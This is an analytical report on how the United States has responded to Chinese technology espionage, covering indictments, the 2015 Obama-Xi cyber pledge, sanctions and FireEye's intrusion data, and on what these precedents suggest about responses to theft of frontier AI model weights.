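# US Responses to Chinese Technology Espionage as a Precedent for AI Weight Theft

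## Chinese technology theft, the tools of response, and what model weights are

Chinese technology espionage is the covert or coerced taking of American designs, software, trade secrets and engineering knowledge by Chinese government agencies, Chinese companies, or people working for either. US officials have complained of it for decades, and the Chinese government has consistently denied sponsoring it. Since 2014 the United States has responded publicly with criminal charges, a pledge between the two countries' presidents, tariffs and trade blacklists. The most capable AI systems, known as frontier models, are stored as files of numbers called weights, and anyone who copies the file can run the model. Predictions of how the United States would respond if China stole such a file have to rest largely on how it responded to earlier thefts.

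The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, counted 224 incidents of Chinese-sponsored espionage against the United States between 2000 and 2023, according to ChinaTechNews' *The Case for Economic Espionage* (2026), and more than half were aimed at commercial technologies. The count can include only detected and publicly reported incidents.

### How the technology leaves

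Hacking is the best-known route. In mid-December 2009, Google detected an attack from China on its corporate network. It disclosed the attack on 12 January 2010 in *A new approach to China* (2010), where its chief legal officer, David Drummond, wrote that the attackers had stolen intellectual property and had also targeted at least twenty other large companies, in industries including finance and chemicals. Drummond wrote that a primary goal was to read the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists. The attackers got into two accounts and saw little beyond subject lines and the dates the accounts were created. The security firm McAfee, which named the campaign Operation Aurora, thought the attackers mainly wanted the companies' source code, and one of its researchers described the systems holding that code as "wide open". The intrusion served both political surveillance and commercial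 theft, and investigators disagreed about which was the main aim. Google announced that it would stop censoring its Chinese search results. The US government responded publicly with a short statement in which Secretary of State Hillary Clinton condemned the attack and asked Beijing to respond.

Insiders don't need hacking tools, because their employers have already given them access. CSIS's *Survey of Suspected Chinese Linked Espionage in the United States since 2000* (2022) includes the case of Dongfan Chung, a former Boeing engineer charged in February 2008. Prosecutors determined that he had been acting on Chinese orders since at least 1979. *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (Tromblay, 2025) ranks insiders as the most damaging route for technology theft. Recruitment often begins lawfully. Chinese state programmes such as Thousand Talents offer money and laboratories to experts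 working abroad, and a recruit commits a crime by bringing along an employer's files.

Some recruiters are undercover intelligence officers. Xu Yanjun, an officer of the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's main civilian intelligence service, invited Western aviation experts to give academic talks. Business is another cover. The US Department of Justice's *Chinese ‘Businesswoman’ Indicted on Charges of Acting as a Foreign Agent* (2026) reports that a grand jury charged Di Jin, a Chinese citizen, on 1 December 2026. Prosecutors allege that Jin worked at the direction of the MSS from 2022, though The Jerusalem Post's *Chinese national charged with acting as unregistered foreign agent in US* describes the targets as US officials, not technology.

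The remaining route is by contract. Foreign companies that wanted to sell or manufacture in China have often had to form joint ventures with Chinese partners and hand over technology as a condition of access. Because the companies agree to these transfers, US criminal law offers little recourse, so the US government has treated the issue as a trade dispute.

### Political and commercial espionage

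US policy distinguishes between political and commercial espionage. Political espionage is spying to learn a rival government's plans or military strength, and US officials regard it as normal conduct between states, something to guard against but not complain about much. Commercial espionage is spying to help one's own companies compete, and US officials call it illegitimate. Segal (2022), in *U.S. Responses to the China Cyber Challenge*, gives an example of how officials treat political espionage. When China came under suspicion for hacking the Office of Personnel Management, which keeps the records of federal employees, Director of National Intelligence James Clapper said that "you have to kind of salute the Chinese for what they did".

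Washington also applies the rule to its own agencies. Clapper stated in September 2013 that they do not steal foreign companies' trade secrets to give American firms an edge, as Business Insider's *INTELLIGENCE CHIEF* (2013) reported. Under the White House's *Executive Order 14086* (2022), collecting trade secrets for that purpose is "not a legitimate objective" of electronic spying. The rule still lets them spy on foreign companies for other purposes. Lewis (2016), in *The US Really Does Want to Constrain Commercial Espionage*, gives the examples of a firm that supplies Iran's nuclear programme, a firm that bribes foreign officials, and firms whose military technology the Pentagon wants to understand. As evidence that the results do not reach American competitors, Lewis cites the archive that Edward Snowden took from the National Security Agency. The people who held it were looking for material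 to embarrass Washington and had produced no such case. This is an argument from silence, but the size of the archive and the holders' motive to search it make it stronger.

Commercial and traditional espionage differ in purpose, which is hard for outsiders to judge. *Evaluating the US-China Cybersecurity Agreement, Part 1* (The Diplomat, 2017) gives the example of stolen weapons designs, which count as traditional espionage even though the manufacturer that builds from them also profits. The 2015 pledge between Barack Obama and Xi Jinping made the same distinction. It covered only theft meant to give companies a competitive advantage and, as Lin (2018) points out in *What the National Counterintelligence and Security Center Really Said*, left both governments free to steal intellectual property for other reasons.

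China does not draw the line there. Its declared position is stricter than the American one. Wang (2016), writing from Fudan University in Shanghai, summarises it in *China's Alternative Roles in Countering International Economic Cyber Espionage* as the view that all cyber espionage is unacceptable. Wang also disputes the accusations, arguing that nobody had shown how secrets pass from army hackers to state-owned companies and into finished products. American analysts describe Chinese practice differently. Segal finds that Chinese officials never seem to have embraced the distinction and often call the American complaints hypocritical. CNAS (2014), another Washington think tank, wrote that Beijing counted economic gain as part of national security, which leaves little difference between commercial and security espionage.

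Support for the distinction has weakened in Washington too. Lawfare traces the question of whether to spy for American companies to the 1970s, when CIA director Stansfield Turner raised it inside the agency and found little support. The essay that ChinaTechNews carried in October 2026 argues that the reasons for not doing so no longer hold, since national security now depends so heavily on private technology. According to The Independent's *Trump leaves Maria Bartiromo speechless after suggesting US is hacking China*, when a television interviewer listed Chinese hacking and theft of intellectual property, President Trump answered, "You don't think we do that to them?" In May 2026, after talks with Xi, he told reporters that "what they do, we do too", according to Nextgov's *Trump says he and Xi discussed cyberattacks and spying between US, China* (2026). Trump didn't distinguish between the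 two kinds of spying in either remark, which makes it harder for diplomats to insist on the difference.

### The Economic Espionage Act

Congress wrote the American side of the distinction into criminal law in the Economic Espionage Act of 1996. The Act protects trade secrets, meaning information that has economic value because others do not know it and that its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret. It creates two crimes. Section 1831, the US Code's *Economic espionage* provision, applies when the thief intends or knows that the theft will benefit a foreign government. Section 1832, theft of trade secrets, does not require any foreign government connection.

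| | Section 1831: economic espionage | Section 1832: theft of trade secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Who benefits | A foreign government, or a body or agent of one | Anyone other than the owner, economically |
| Other elements | None beyond knowingly taking the secret | Intent or knowledge that the owner will suffer injury; a secret related to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce |
| Maximum prison term | 15 years | 10 years |
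| Maximum fine, individual | $5 million | $250,000 |
| Maximum fine, organisation | $10 million or three times the secret's value, whichever is greater | $5 million or three times the secret's value, whichever is greater |

The $250,000 figure comes from the Congressional Research Service (2014), because Section 1832 refers only to the general federal rules on fines. Both sections cover copying, downloading and transmitting secrets as well as physically removing them. They also apply to anyone who attempts or conspires to steal a secret or knowingly receives a stolen one. Prosecutors have used Section 1832 far more often. They can show a jury that an engineer took files to a competitor, but proof that the engineer meant to help Beijing may be in China or in classified intercepts.

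In December 2012 Congress extended Section 1832 to cover secrets related to products or services "used in" commerce. That April an appeals court had thrown out the conviction of Sergey Aleynikov, a programmer who had taken trading software from Goldman Sachs, because the bank used the software in-house and never meant to sell it. Without the amendment, Section 1832 might not have covered an AI company's unreleased internal model.

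According to the Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage*, the Act applies to conduct abroad if the offender is American or if any act furthering the crime takes place in the United States. A hacker in Shanghai who copies files from a server in California therefore commits a crime under US law, but would be difficult to arrest.

### The ladder of responses

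Prosecution is one of several things a government can do about a theft. From mildest to most severe, the main options are:

1. Private protest: officials raise the theft behind closed doors, as Obama did with Xi at a summit in 2013.
2. Public blame: the government names the state responsible, alone or with allies.
3. Criminal charges: prosecutors indict the hackers, officers or insiders, even those they cannot arrest.
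4. Sanctions and blacklists: agencies cut named companies or people off from American money, goods or technology.
5. Tariffs: the government taxes imports from the offending country, including those of firms that stole nothing.
6. Technical disruption: agencies take away the intruders' tools, for instance by seizing servers or removing malware from victims' machines.
7. Offensive cyber operations: military or intelligence units break into or damage systems in the other country.
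8. Force: the armed forces strike, which international law permits in self-defence against an "armed attack".

The order is approximate. A broad tariff can cost China far more than a covert raid on one server. Sanctions also vary considerably in severity. In October 2026, the US government imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities linked to the theft of AI secrets from Google. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that these sanctions bar Americans from buying significant stakes in the entities or investing in their debt. Blocking sanctions would have gone further by freezing any assets the entities hold in the United States.

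Each of these responses requires attribution, which means identifying who carried out an intrusion and, if the government chooses, announcing it. Investigators may trace an attack to a computer in China and still not know whether the attacker worked for the state. Announcing a finding also carries risks. Segal writes that before 2013 American officials hesitated to accuse China publicly, partly for fear of exposing how they knew and partly because they wanted Beijing's help with the global recession and the nuclear programmes of Iran and North Korea.

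Most of these measures aim at deterrence by punishment, which discourages an act by threatening penalties afterwards. It works only if the other side expects to be caught and expects the penalty to outweigh the gain. Deterrence by denial discourages the act by making it harder or less rewarding, through better-guarded networks, closer vetting of staff, or limits on the equipment a thief would need to use what was stolen. Technical disruption combines elements of both.

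### Weights, blueprints and distillation

A modern AI model is a very large network of simple calculations, and its weights are the numbers that set how strongly each part of the network influences the next. Training improves the model's outputs by repeatedly adjusting the weights as the network processes enormous amounts of data. Training a frontier model takes weeks or months on vast numbers of specialised chips, but the resulting weights take up little storage space. A trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, fill about two terabytes, the capacity of an ordinary external drive.

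A thief who steals the design of a machine still has to build it and keep it running. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, Lohn (2026) gives the example of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the circuits on advanced chips. They are difficult to build even with stolen designs, and keeping them running takes unwritten know-how that teams of engineers have built up over decades. Wang, defending China, similarly argues that secrets obtained by spying are too fragmentary to explain the country's progress. Model weights, by contrast, are the finished product. A thief with the software and enough suitable chips to run them can immediately use a model that works as well as the original, without paying to train it, and can also retrain it to remove its safeguards. But weights do not reveal how to train the next model, which is why Lohn lists algorithms and unwritten know-how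 as separate targets. A stolen model also loses value as newer ones overtake it.

The motive for stealing weights may also be non-commercial. Lohn told a congressional commission in April 2026 that Anthropic was withholding Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, from general release, and that China would have to steal it to learn what it could do. A Chinese agency that stole the weights for that reason would be studying a rival's capabilities, which is close to what Lewis says American agencies do to foreign arms makers.

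Distillation is another way to obtain a model's capabilities. A developer sends another company's model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model on them. This produces an imitation, often a weaker one, without access to the original weights. Copying weights from a company's servers without permission is the kind of act the 1996 law describes, but Lohn considered it uncertain whether federal laws on computer fraud, digital copyright or economic espionage prohibited distillation.

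## Charging hackers who stay in China: the 2014 indictment of five army officers

On 19 May 2014 the US Department of Justice announced criminal charges against five officers of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, for hacking five companies and a trade union. The department's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations* describes these as the first charges against known state actors for hacking. All five officers were in China, which has no extradition treaty with the United States, so a trial was very unlikely and the case became a test of what criminal charges can achieve without one.

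### Tracing the intrusions to Unit 61398

Some of the evidence was already public. Mandiant's *APT1* (2013) described a hacking group that the American security firm had followed for seven years. (APT stands for "advanced persistent threat", security firms' label for such groups.) Since 2006 the group had broken into 141 organisations in twenty industries and stayed in their networks for an average of 356 days. It took 6.5 terabytes of compressed data from one victim over ten months, more than three times the size of the trillion-weight model described earlier.

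Mandiant's case was circumstantial and used no classified intelligence. Over two years its analysts watched the hackers log in to their attack servers 1,905 times. In more than 97% of those sessions the hackers used internet addresses registered in Shanghai and computers set to simplified Chinese. Two of the four Shanghai networks they used served the Pudong New Area, where Unit 61398, a signals intelligence unit of the PLA, occupied a twelve-storey building. The unit trained its staff in network operations and required them to know English, and 87% of the victims had their headquarters in English-speaking countries. Mandiant could think of only one other explanation, that a second, secret organisation was doing the same work right next to the unit, and it concluded that the group was Unit 61398.

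The criminal investigation had begun before Mandiant published its report. David Hickton became US attorney, the chief federal prosecutor, in Pittsburgh in 2010. He told CyberWire's *10 years on* (2024) that the heads of US Steel and the United Steelworkers union had asked him over breakfast to go after the hackers stealing from local industry. He assigned eight of his roughly forty lawyers, some indirectly, to a new cyber and national security group. By his estimate, he then spent a thousand hours with the victims' executives and boards, who needed convincing that a prosecution would not bring further attacks on them. To keep the case secret, he did not introduce the victims to one another until three days before the announcement, and even then he feared that one would back out. None of the colleagues he asked at the Justice Department would sign the indictment with him.

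### The charges

An indictment is a formal accusation approved by a grand jury, a panel of citizens who hear only the prosecution's side. The U.S. Department of Justice (2014) filed this one under seal on 1 May and published it on the day of the announcement. It named Sun Kailiang, Wen Xinyu, Huang Zhenyu, Gu Chunhui and Wang Dong, whom Mandiant had profiled under his online name, UglyGorilla.

Each man faced 31 counts, of which 23 were for computer crimes, six for aggravated identity theft, one for economic espionage under Section 1831, and one for trade secret theft under Section 1832. Only the economic espionage count would have required prosecutors to prove at trial that anyone meant to benefit the Chinese government.

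Prosecutors alleged that in February 2008 Sun sent an e-mail to about nineteen senior Alcoa employees from an account under a misspelled version of a board member's name. The attachment looked like an agenda for the shareholders' meeting, but opening it installed software that gave the hackers access. They usually worked through hijacked computers in the United States to hide their location. Their working hours helped to expose them, because at one internet provider they switched their domain names on at the start of the Shanghai business day and off at lunch, in the evening and at weekends. That pattern suggests salaried staff more than freelancers.

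| Victim | Dealings with China at the time | What the hackers allegedly took |
|---|---|---|
| Westinghouse | Building four nuclear plants for a state-owned company and negotiating over more | Design specifications for pipes; executives' e-mails on negotiating strategy |
| SolarWorld (US subsidiaries) | Leading a trade case against Chinese solar manufacturers | Thousands of e-mails and files on finances, production, costs and legal strategy |
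| US Steel | Trade cases against Chinese steelmakers | Names and descriptions of more than 1,700 computers |
| Allegheny Technologies | Joint venture and trade dispute with the same state-owned steelmaker | Usernames and passwords of at least 7,000 employees |
| United Steelworkers | Campaigning against Chinese trade practices | Senior officials' e-mails on strategy |
| Alcoa | Partnership with a state-owned company to buy into a foreign mining firm | At least 2,907 e-mails, some of them about the purchase |

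The indictment accuses the hackers of stealing designs or production methods only from Westinghouse and SolarWorld. They took correspondence from the other victims, or passwords and lists that would help them break in again.

### How SolarWorld's files could help a competitor

SolarWorld was the lead petitioner in a case before the US Commerce Department and the International Trade Commission. It accused Chinese manufacturers of receiving unfair subsidies and of dumping, which means selling abroad below a fair price. On 3 May 2012, about two weeks before one of the department's preliminary rulings, Wen allegedly broke into the company's computers and took e-mails and files belonging to three senior executives. There were at least twelve more intrusions by late September.

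Prosecutors described four ways in which a Chinese competitor could have used the material:

- The chief financial officer's cash-flow spreadsheets showed how long SolarWorld could survive a financial or market shock.
- Details of the production line would have let a competitor copy its methods without paying for the research.
- The cost of every manufacturing input would have shown a competitor how to undercut SolarWorld's prices.
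- Confidential messages between SolarWorld and its lawyers would have revealed its plans in the trade case, including documents that the Chinese side had no right to see.

All of this concerns what a competitor could have done with the files. Prosecutors did not identify a solar company that had received them. They had better evidence of a connection in the steel industry. They alleged that a state-owned steel company had hired Unit 61398 and that Huang spent several years programming a "secret" database of corporate intelligence for it. Wang's objection that nobody had shown how secrets get from army hackers to Chinese companies is therefore stronger for solar panels than for steel. No court has tested the allegations about either industry.

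### What an indictment can do without an arrest

The most immediate use of such an indictment is to publish evidence. *Persistent Enforcement* (Hinck and Maurer, 2020) points out that prosecutors must be ready to prove their claims in open court, a higher standard than officials must meet for a public statement. *Evolutions in the U.S. Chinese-Hacking Indictment Strategy* (Bund, 2020) reports that John Demers, a senior Justice Department official, described the test as convincing twelve people new to the subject with only unclassified evidence. Such evidence can persuade allies and security researchers who would not take an anonymous official's word.

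Charges also restrict travel, because the accused risk arrest in any country that cooperates with American police. Segal reports in *The Top Five Cyber Policy Developments of 2014* that US officials hoped this risk would deter younger hackers who wanted to visit the United States.

Other agencies can then build on the case. In March 2025 the Justice Department charged two members of Silk Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group. According to FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, the group had penetrated the Treasury's network, and the Treasury sanctioned one of the two in January and the other in March.

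Finally, charges show which kinds of spying Washington refuses to accept. It charged the PLA officers over commercial secrets but brought no charges over the theft of federal personnel records, which Hinck and Maurer say it treated as traditional espionage. But they also note that once indictments become routine, a government that sees no charges after a hack may conclude that Washington tolerates it.

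Detailed charges can also expose American intelligence methods, and other countries could charge American military hackers in return. The delay before charges is another problem, especially for stolen model weights. Sun allegedly took Westinghouse's pipe designs in May 2010, four years before the indictment. Reactor designs stay useful for decades, but a stolen AI model might be obsolete before prosecutors were ready to charge anyone.

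### Beijing's reaction

China responded the same day. In the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China Reacts Strongly to US Announcement of Indictment Against Chinese Personnel* (2014), spokesman Qin Gang said that the charges rested on "deliberately fabricated facts" and that the Chinese government and military had never stolen trade secrets online. He accused the United States of large-scale hacking of its own and announced that China was suspending the China-US Cyber Working Group, the two governments' forum for discussing such disputes. DW's *China summons US ambassador over cyberspying charges* (2014) reported that Beijing had summoned the American ambassador, Max Baucus. The Defence Ministry warned of "serious damage" to military relations, according to Time (2014).

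Segal thought losing the working group hurt both countries, since it had given them a place to discuss cyber conflict and third-party attacks on critical infrastructure. He also noticed more pressure on American technology companies in China, though he attributed part of it to Edward Snowden's revelations about US surveillance. Still, China's response was much milder than Hickton had feared. He told CyberWire that before the announcement nobody could rule out a trade war, or China seizing American companies or imprisoning Americans.

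### Whether indictments deter

Hickton considers Xi Jinping's 2015 pledge against commercial hacking a far better result than five convictions would have been. He brought the case, so he has an interest in seeing it as a success. The charges were also not the only pressure on Xi, since US officials had signaled just before he met Barack Obama that they might impose sanctions.

By the end of 2018 the Justice Department had charged several more groups of Chinese hackers. Goldsmith and Williams (2018), in *The Failure of the United States’ Chinese-Hacking Indictment Strategy*, called the policy "a magnificent failure" when judged by its stated aims. Their main argument is that embarrassing a few hackers and limiting their travel is a small penalty compared with the billions of dollars' worth of commercial information China gains. They acknowledge reports that Chinese commercial hacking fell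 for a time after 2014, but think improved concealment and Xi's crackdown on unauthorised hacking explain the fall better than the charges do. They add that indictments may do harm, because a government that publicises its losses and then fails to punish anyone looks defenceless, which may encourage other countries to steal from it.

The argument about costs is persuasive, and neither Bund nor Hinck and Maurer claim that indictments alone stopped the theft. The claim that indictments do harm has less evidence, since Goldsmith and Williams do not name a government that stole more because it had seen the United States respond with indictments. They also concede that charges might work alongside trade measures or secret cyber operations, whose effects outsiders cannot easily measure.

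Hinck and Maurer counted at least 24 cases since 2014 in which the Justice Department had charged foreigners over hacking or online influence campaigns with known or suspected state backing. The cases contained 195 counts against 93 people. Seven cases were against Chinese hackers, seven against Iranians, six against Russians, three against Syrians and one against a North Korean. Only 6% of the accused (five or six people) had been arrested, and no case named a high-ranking official.

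They agree that criminal charges harm foreign governments too little to make them stop. They instead propose "persistent enforcement", modelled on the fight against organised crime, in which police try to keep reducing criminals' gains without expecting to end crime. By that standard, charges succeed if they establish who was responsible, disrupt the hackers' work, win allies' support or prepare the way for sanctions.

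The results on these measures are mixed. Twelve allied governments issued supporting statements when the United States charged members of the Chinese group APT10 in December 2018, but the Treasury blocked the sanctions the Justice Department wanted. No ally had brought similar charges. The comparison with organised crime is also weak, because police can usually arrest gang members. And it is hard to say what would count as failure if the aim is no longer to stop the theft.

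Bund argues that the 2014 indictment was aimed at China's leaders, as part of a campaign for a specific concession, the promise that Xi made in 2015. Later indictments, he argues, were also meant as messages to allies, companies and other hostile governments, so Chinese behaviour is only one measure of their success. Citing the security firm CrowdStrike, he also writes that the hacking groups APT1, APT3 and APT10 all stopped operating in their original form after criminal charges exposed their methods.

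That is the best evidence that indictments disrupt hacking, though it has other possible explanations. *Mandiant Exposes APT1* (Mcwhorter, 2013) had already announced Mandiant's detailed exposure of the group on 19 February 2013. According to the indictment, the conspirators changed the registration details of five of their domains around the following day, and one conspirator set up a new domain in April 2014. Publicity alone had not shut the group down, so the charges may have added something. But the PLA also reorganised in early 2016, and Bund himself writes that the spying then resumed under the Ministry of State Security. At best, the charges caused China some delay and some retraining.

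### When the accused can be arrested

A few weeks after the PLA indictment, police in Canada arrested Su Bin, a Chinese aviation specialist, at the request of the United States. Su had worked with two members of the Chinese military who broke into the networks of Boeing and other defence contractors. He supplied inside information that helped them find the valuable files. Between October 2008 and March 2014 they took data on 32 American projects, including the F-22 and F-35 fighters and the C-17 transport plane, according to The Register's *Chinese hacker jailed for shipping aerospace secrets home* (2016). In one e-mail Su wrote that the data would help China "stand easily on the giant's shoulders".

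Su pleaded guilty in March 2016 to one count of conspiring to hack computers and to export military data illegally. That July, a judge in Los Angeles sentenced him to 46 months in prison and a $10,000 fine, as The Washington Times (2016) reported. John Carlin, who ran the Justice Department's national security division at the time, later wrote that the arrest had a large effect on Chinese thinking, although the public barely noticed it. Carlin had an interest in saying so, but the case did put a member of a long-running operation in an American prison, which indicting an absent officer could not do. It also shows that prosecutors will charge the theft of weapons designs, which US officials otherwise regard as traditional espionage. They could presumably do the same if China stole model weights for military reasons.

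In February 2020 the Justice Department charged four more PLA members over the 2017 breach of Equifax, an American credit reporting agency. Investigators had identified the hackers even though they routed their traffic through about 34 servers in nearly twenty countries and wiped log files every day. But the four were in China, and Williams wrote in Brookings' *The Dubious Strategy of Indicting the Chinese Equifax Hackers* that they would almost certainly never stand trial. He called the charges "hopelessly anemic" as a response to one of the largest thefts of personal data ever recorded.

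The two cases differed mostly in where the accused were. An interviewee in Johansson (2026) said that extradition works best when a suspect travels to a third country. In 2025, Italian police arrested Xu Zewei, whom prosecutors accuse of hacking for the Chinese state during the COVID-19 pandemic, and Italy has since extradited him. FDD's *U.S. Conducts Rare Extradition of Alleged Chinese Cyber Spy* (2026) calls such extraditions rare.

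The five officers charged in 2014 do not appear to have made that mistake. The FBI kept pursuing all of them, according to Tripwire's *The Ten Most Wanted Hackers by the FBI*, and none had been tried when Hickton gave his interview in May 2024. There is no public record of an arrest since then, or of whether the army punished, promoted or reassigned them.

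## A pledge between leaders: the 2015 Obama–Xi agreement and how it eroded

On 25 September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would hack companies to help its own firms compete. The United States had sought this promise since at least 2013, and Hickton justifies the PLA indictment largely by citing it. Chinese intrusions into American companies fell sharply in those years, but the decline began more than a year before the pledge.

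### The threat of sanctions

In April 2015 Obama created a way to punish hackers without a trial. *Executive Order 13694* (The White House, 2015) lets the Treasury secretary, after consulting the attorney general and the secretary of state, freeze the American assets of people or companies behind serious foreign hacking. Americans may not do business with those sanctioned, who are also barred from entering the United States. The Treasury does not have to warn them first, since a warning would give them time to move their money.

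Under the order, the Treasury can sanction not only hackers but also foreign companies that knowingly use trade secrets someone else stole by hacking. This matters because a state-owned company that sells abroad has a lot to lose, while an army officer in Shanghai probably has no American bank account to freeze. The theft must contribute to a "significant threat" to American security, foreign policy or the economy, but officials decide whether it does and need not convince a jury.

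The administration did not use the order against China that spring or summer. On 30 August The Washington Post reported that the White House was drawing up sanctions against Chinese companies and individuals that had profited from stolen secrets. The Post's anonymous sources called the package "unprecedented", according to Fortune (2015), and expected a decision within two weeks. *White House Readying Sanctions Plan Against Chinese Firms for Cybertheft* (Paletta and Davis, 2015) reported that officials expected to target about five companies but had not made a final decision to go ahead.

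Xi was due in Washington a few weeks later for his first state visit. *Xi's First State Visit to US* (Glaser and Vitello 2016) describes the leak as timed to force action before he arrived. In late August Obama's national security adviser, Susan Rice, had apparently warned officials in Beijing that continued theft would spoil the summit. Xi agreed to send as his envoy Meng Jianzhu, a Communist Party Politburo member who oversaw the country's police and courts.

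Meng spent 9 to 12 September in Washington. The White House's *Readout of Senior Administration Officials' Meeting* (The American Presidency Project, 2015) lists the Treasury, which would have imposed any sanctions, among the agencies that met his delegation. Hackett (2015) reported in *Obama administration will hold China sanctions after all* that the two sides reached what an American official called "substantial agreement" after an all-night session, and that the administration put the sanctions on hold. Obama kept up the pressure in public, calling the alleged theft "an act of aggression that has to stop" on 16 September, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*.

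This sequence is good evidence that the threat of sanctions helped to produce the pledge, since Beijing sent a very senior official within two weeks of the leak. It is much weaker evidence that the threat reduced hacking. Xi could make the pledge without admitting to any hacking, and three days before the announcement he told The Wall Street Journal that his government did not steal commercial secrets "in any form".

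### What the two governments promised

The pledge is not a treaty. Each government published its own list of results from the visit, and the key sentence is the same in The White House's *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015) and in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015). Each part of that sentence limits what it covers:

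- **"Neither country's government."** The promise binds the two governments, not their companies or citizens. Obama told reporters that Xi had said he could not guarantee the behaviour of all 1.3 billion people in China.
- **"Will conduct or knowingly support."** This covers official hackers and any contractors or freelancers whom officials knowingly back. To show a breach by a contractor, an accuser needs evidence of what officials knew.
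- **"Cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property."** Intellectual property here includes trade secrets and other confidential business information, such as the e-mails about negotiations that the PLA officers allegedly took. The clause leaves out an employee who walks off with blueprints and a company that hands over technology to gain access to the Chinese market.
- **"With the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors."** Both governments remained free to hack companies for military or political reasons.

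People often quote the last condition as "for commercial advantage", which was Obama's wording at the press conference, according to the transcript in The American Presidency Project's *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015). Xi, speaking through an interpreter, mentioned no purpose and said that neither government would engage in or knowingly support online theft of intellectual property. Taken literally, his version was stricter, and it fits China's declared view that all cyber espionage is unacceptable, but his government published the narrower wording.

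Intent is the hardest of the pledge's conditions for outsiders to judge. Segal and Laskai point out in *A New Old Threat* that the pledge might not cover attacks on defence contractors or on makers of technology with both civilian and military uses, which includes frontier AI models. Hacking an American AI company to give Chinese developers its model weights would break the pledge, but Beijing could argue that hacking it to study the model's abilities would not.

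China's list also includes a broader sentence, under technology trade, covering misappropriation by any method. But it only has the two countries "affirm" that states "should not" do this, which is weaker than agreeing not to do it.

Neither list provides for inspections or penalties. The governments agreed to answer each other's requests for help with hacking investigations, to set up a hotline, and to hold talks between ministers twice a year. The ministers would review how quickly and well each side had answered requests, but not whether either side was still stealing. China's delegation was to include the MSS, which American officials and analysts later blamed for much of the renewed commercial hacking.

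Any penalty would therefore have to come from Washington. At the press conference, Obama said the question was whether "words [were] followed by actions", and that he could still impose sanctions. Three years later, Segal and Laskai were still urging the US government to use his sanctions order against Chinese companies that profited from hacking.

Glaser and Vitello also describe a promise not to attack each other's critical infrastructure in peacetime. Neither government's list contains one.

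Other countries soon adopted the same language. China made a similar deal with Britain a month later, and in November 2015 the G20 leaders agreed that no country should hack to steal intellectual property for commercial gain. Burke (2021) writes in *The Obama-Xi Summit and the Prospects for a Global Norm* that no Chinese leader had previously recognised the American distinction between commercial hacking and hacking for national security. In 2018 Segal and Laskai thought Chinese leaders had embraced this distinction, but by 2022 Segal had concluded that they never seemed to have done so. The leaders' later conduct makes his 2022 view more believable.

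### FireEye's count of Chinese intrusions

Most claims that the pledge worked rely on FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016). FireEye, an American security firm that owned Mandiant, studied 72 hacking groups that it suspected of operating from China or serving Chinese state interests. It used evidence from February 2013 to May 2016, collected through Mandiant's investigations of break-ins, FireEye's monitoring service and its security products. It counted a compromise whenever a group entered a victim's network from outside.

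FireEye found 262 compromises, 182 on the networks of American organisations and 80 on networks in 25 other countries. Its monthly count of active compromises fell steeply from mid-2014.

FireEye did not print monthly figures, so published counts are readings from its graph and differ slightly. Segal's widely repeated summary, in *The U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later*, gives a fall from 60 in February 2013 to fewer than 10 by May 2016. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) gives more than 70 in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016. MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* (2016) gives a peak of just over 70 in September 2013 and a level of 10 by the start of September 2015. All describe a very large drop, which Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) put at 90% in two years.

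The graph shows all intrusions under way in a given month, not only new ones, so a break-in that lasted a year appears twelve times. Sixty new intrusions a month would have exceeded FireEye's total of 262 within five months. The line could therefore have fallen because hackers broke into fewer networks, because victims removed them sooner, or both.

The data have other limits:

- FireEye could see mainly its own customers and the victims who called it in.
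- It counted every kind of intrusion, against public bodies as well as companies. The graph therefore cannot show how much commercial theft fell, which is what the pledge was about.
- The most recent months may be too low. The blog emptywheel pointed out that companies might later call FireEye in about break-ins that had started months or years before.

Late discovery could make the last part of the fall look too steep, but it doesn't explain well a decline that had already lasted nearly two years. The directors of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the CIA also said in 2016 that they were seeing less Chinese hacking, according to MIT Technology Review. FireEye had no commercial reason to invent a decline. When it announced layoffs of about a tenth of its staff in August 2016, its executives blamed the drop in Chinese activity.

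### Why the hacking fell

Since the decline began in mid-2014, the pledge of September 2015 cannot have started it. The most that its supporters can claim is that it kept hacking low afterwards or pushed it lower. The other proposed causes fit the dates to different degrees:

| Possible cause | Date | Fit with the decline |
|---|---|---|
| Xi's anti-corruption drive and tighter control of hacking | From late 2012 | Under way before the fall and throughout it |
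| Indictment of five PLA officers | May 2014 | Immediately before the fall |
| Threat of sanctions | April to September 2015 | Too late for the start; fits a further drop before Xi's visit |
| The pledge | September 2015 | After most of the fall |
| Reorganisation of the PLA | Officially from December 2015 | After most of the fall, though preparations began earlier |
| Move to stealthier hacking | Uncertain | Could make the fall look larger than it was |

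FireEye saw a further drop just before Xi's visit and suggested that China might have arranged it to avoid bad publicity. The drop is the best evidence in the data that American pressure in 2015 affected the hacking itself. But the hacking was already well into a decline by then, and a pause for the summit would explain the drop as well as a change of policy would.

American officials gave the indictment more credit. In The Washington Post's *Following U.S. indictments, China shifts commercial hacking away from military* (2015), current and former officials said that the PLA had scaled back its theft of commercial secrets after the charges and had not substantially resumed it. The timing supports their account, though some of them were assessing their own government's policy. According to the headline, however, China had shifted the hacking away from the military. If the work had moved to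 a civilian agency, the charges had changed who did the hacking more than how much of it China did.

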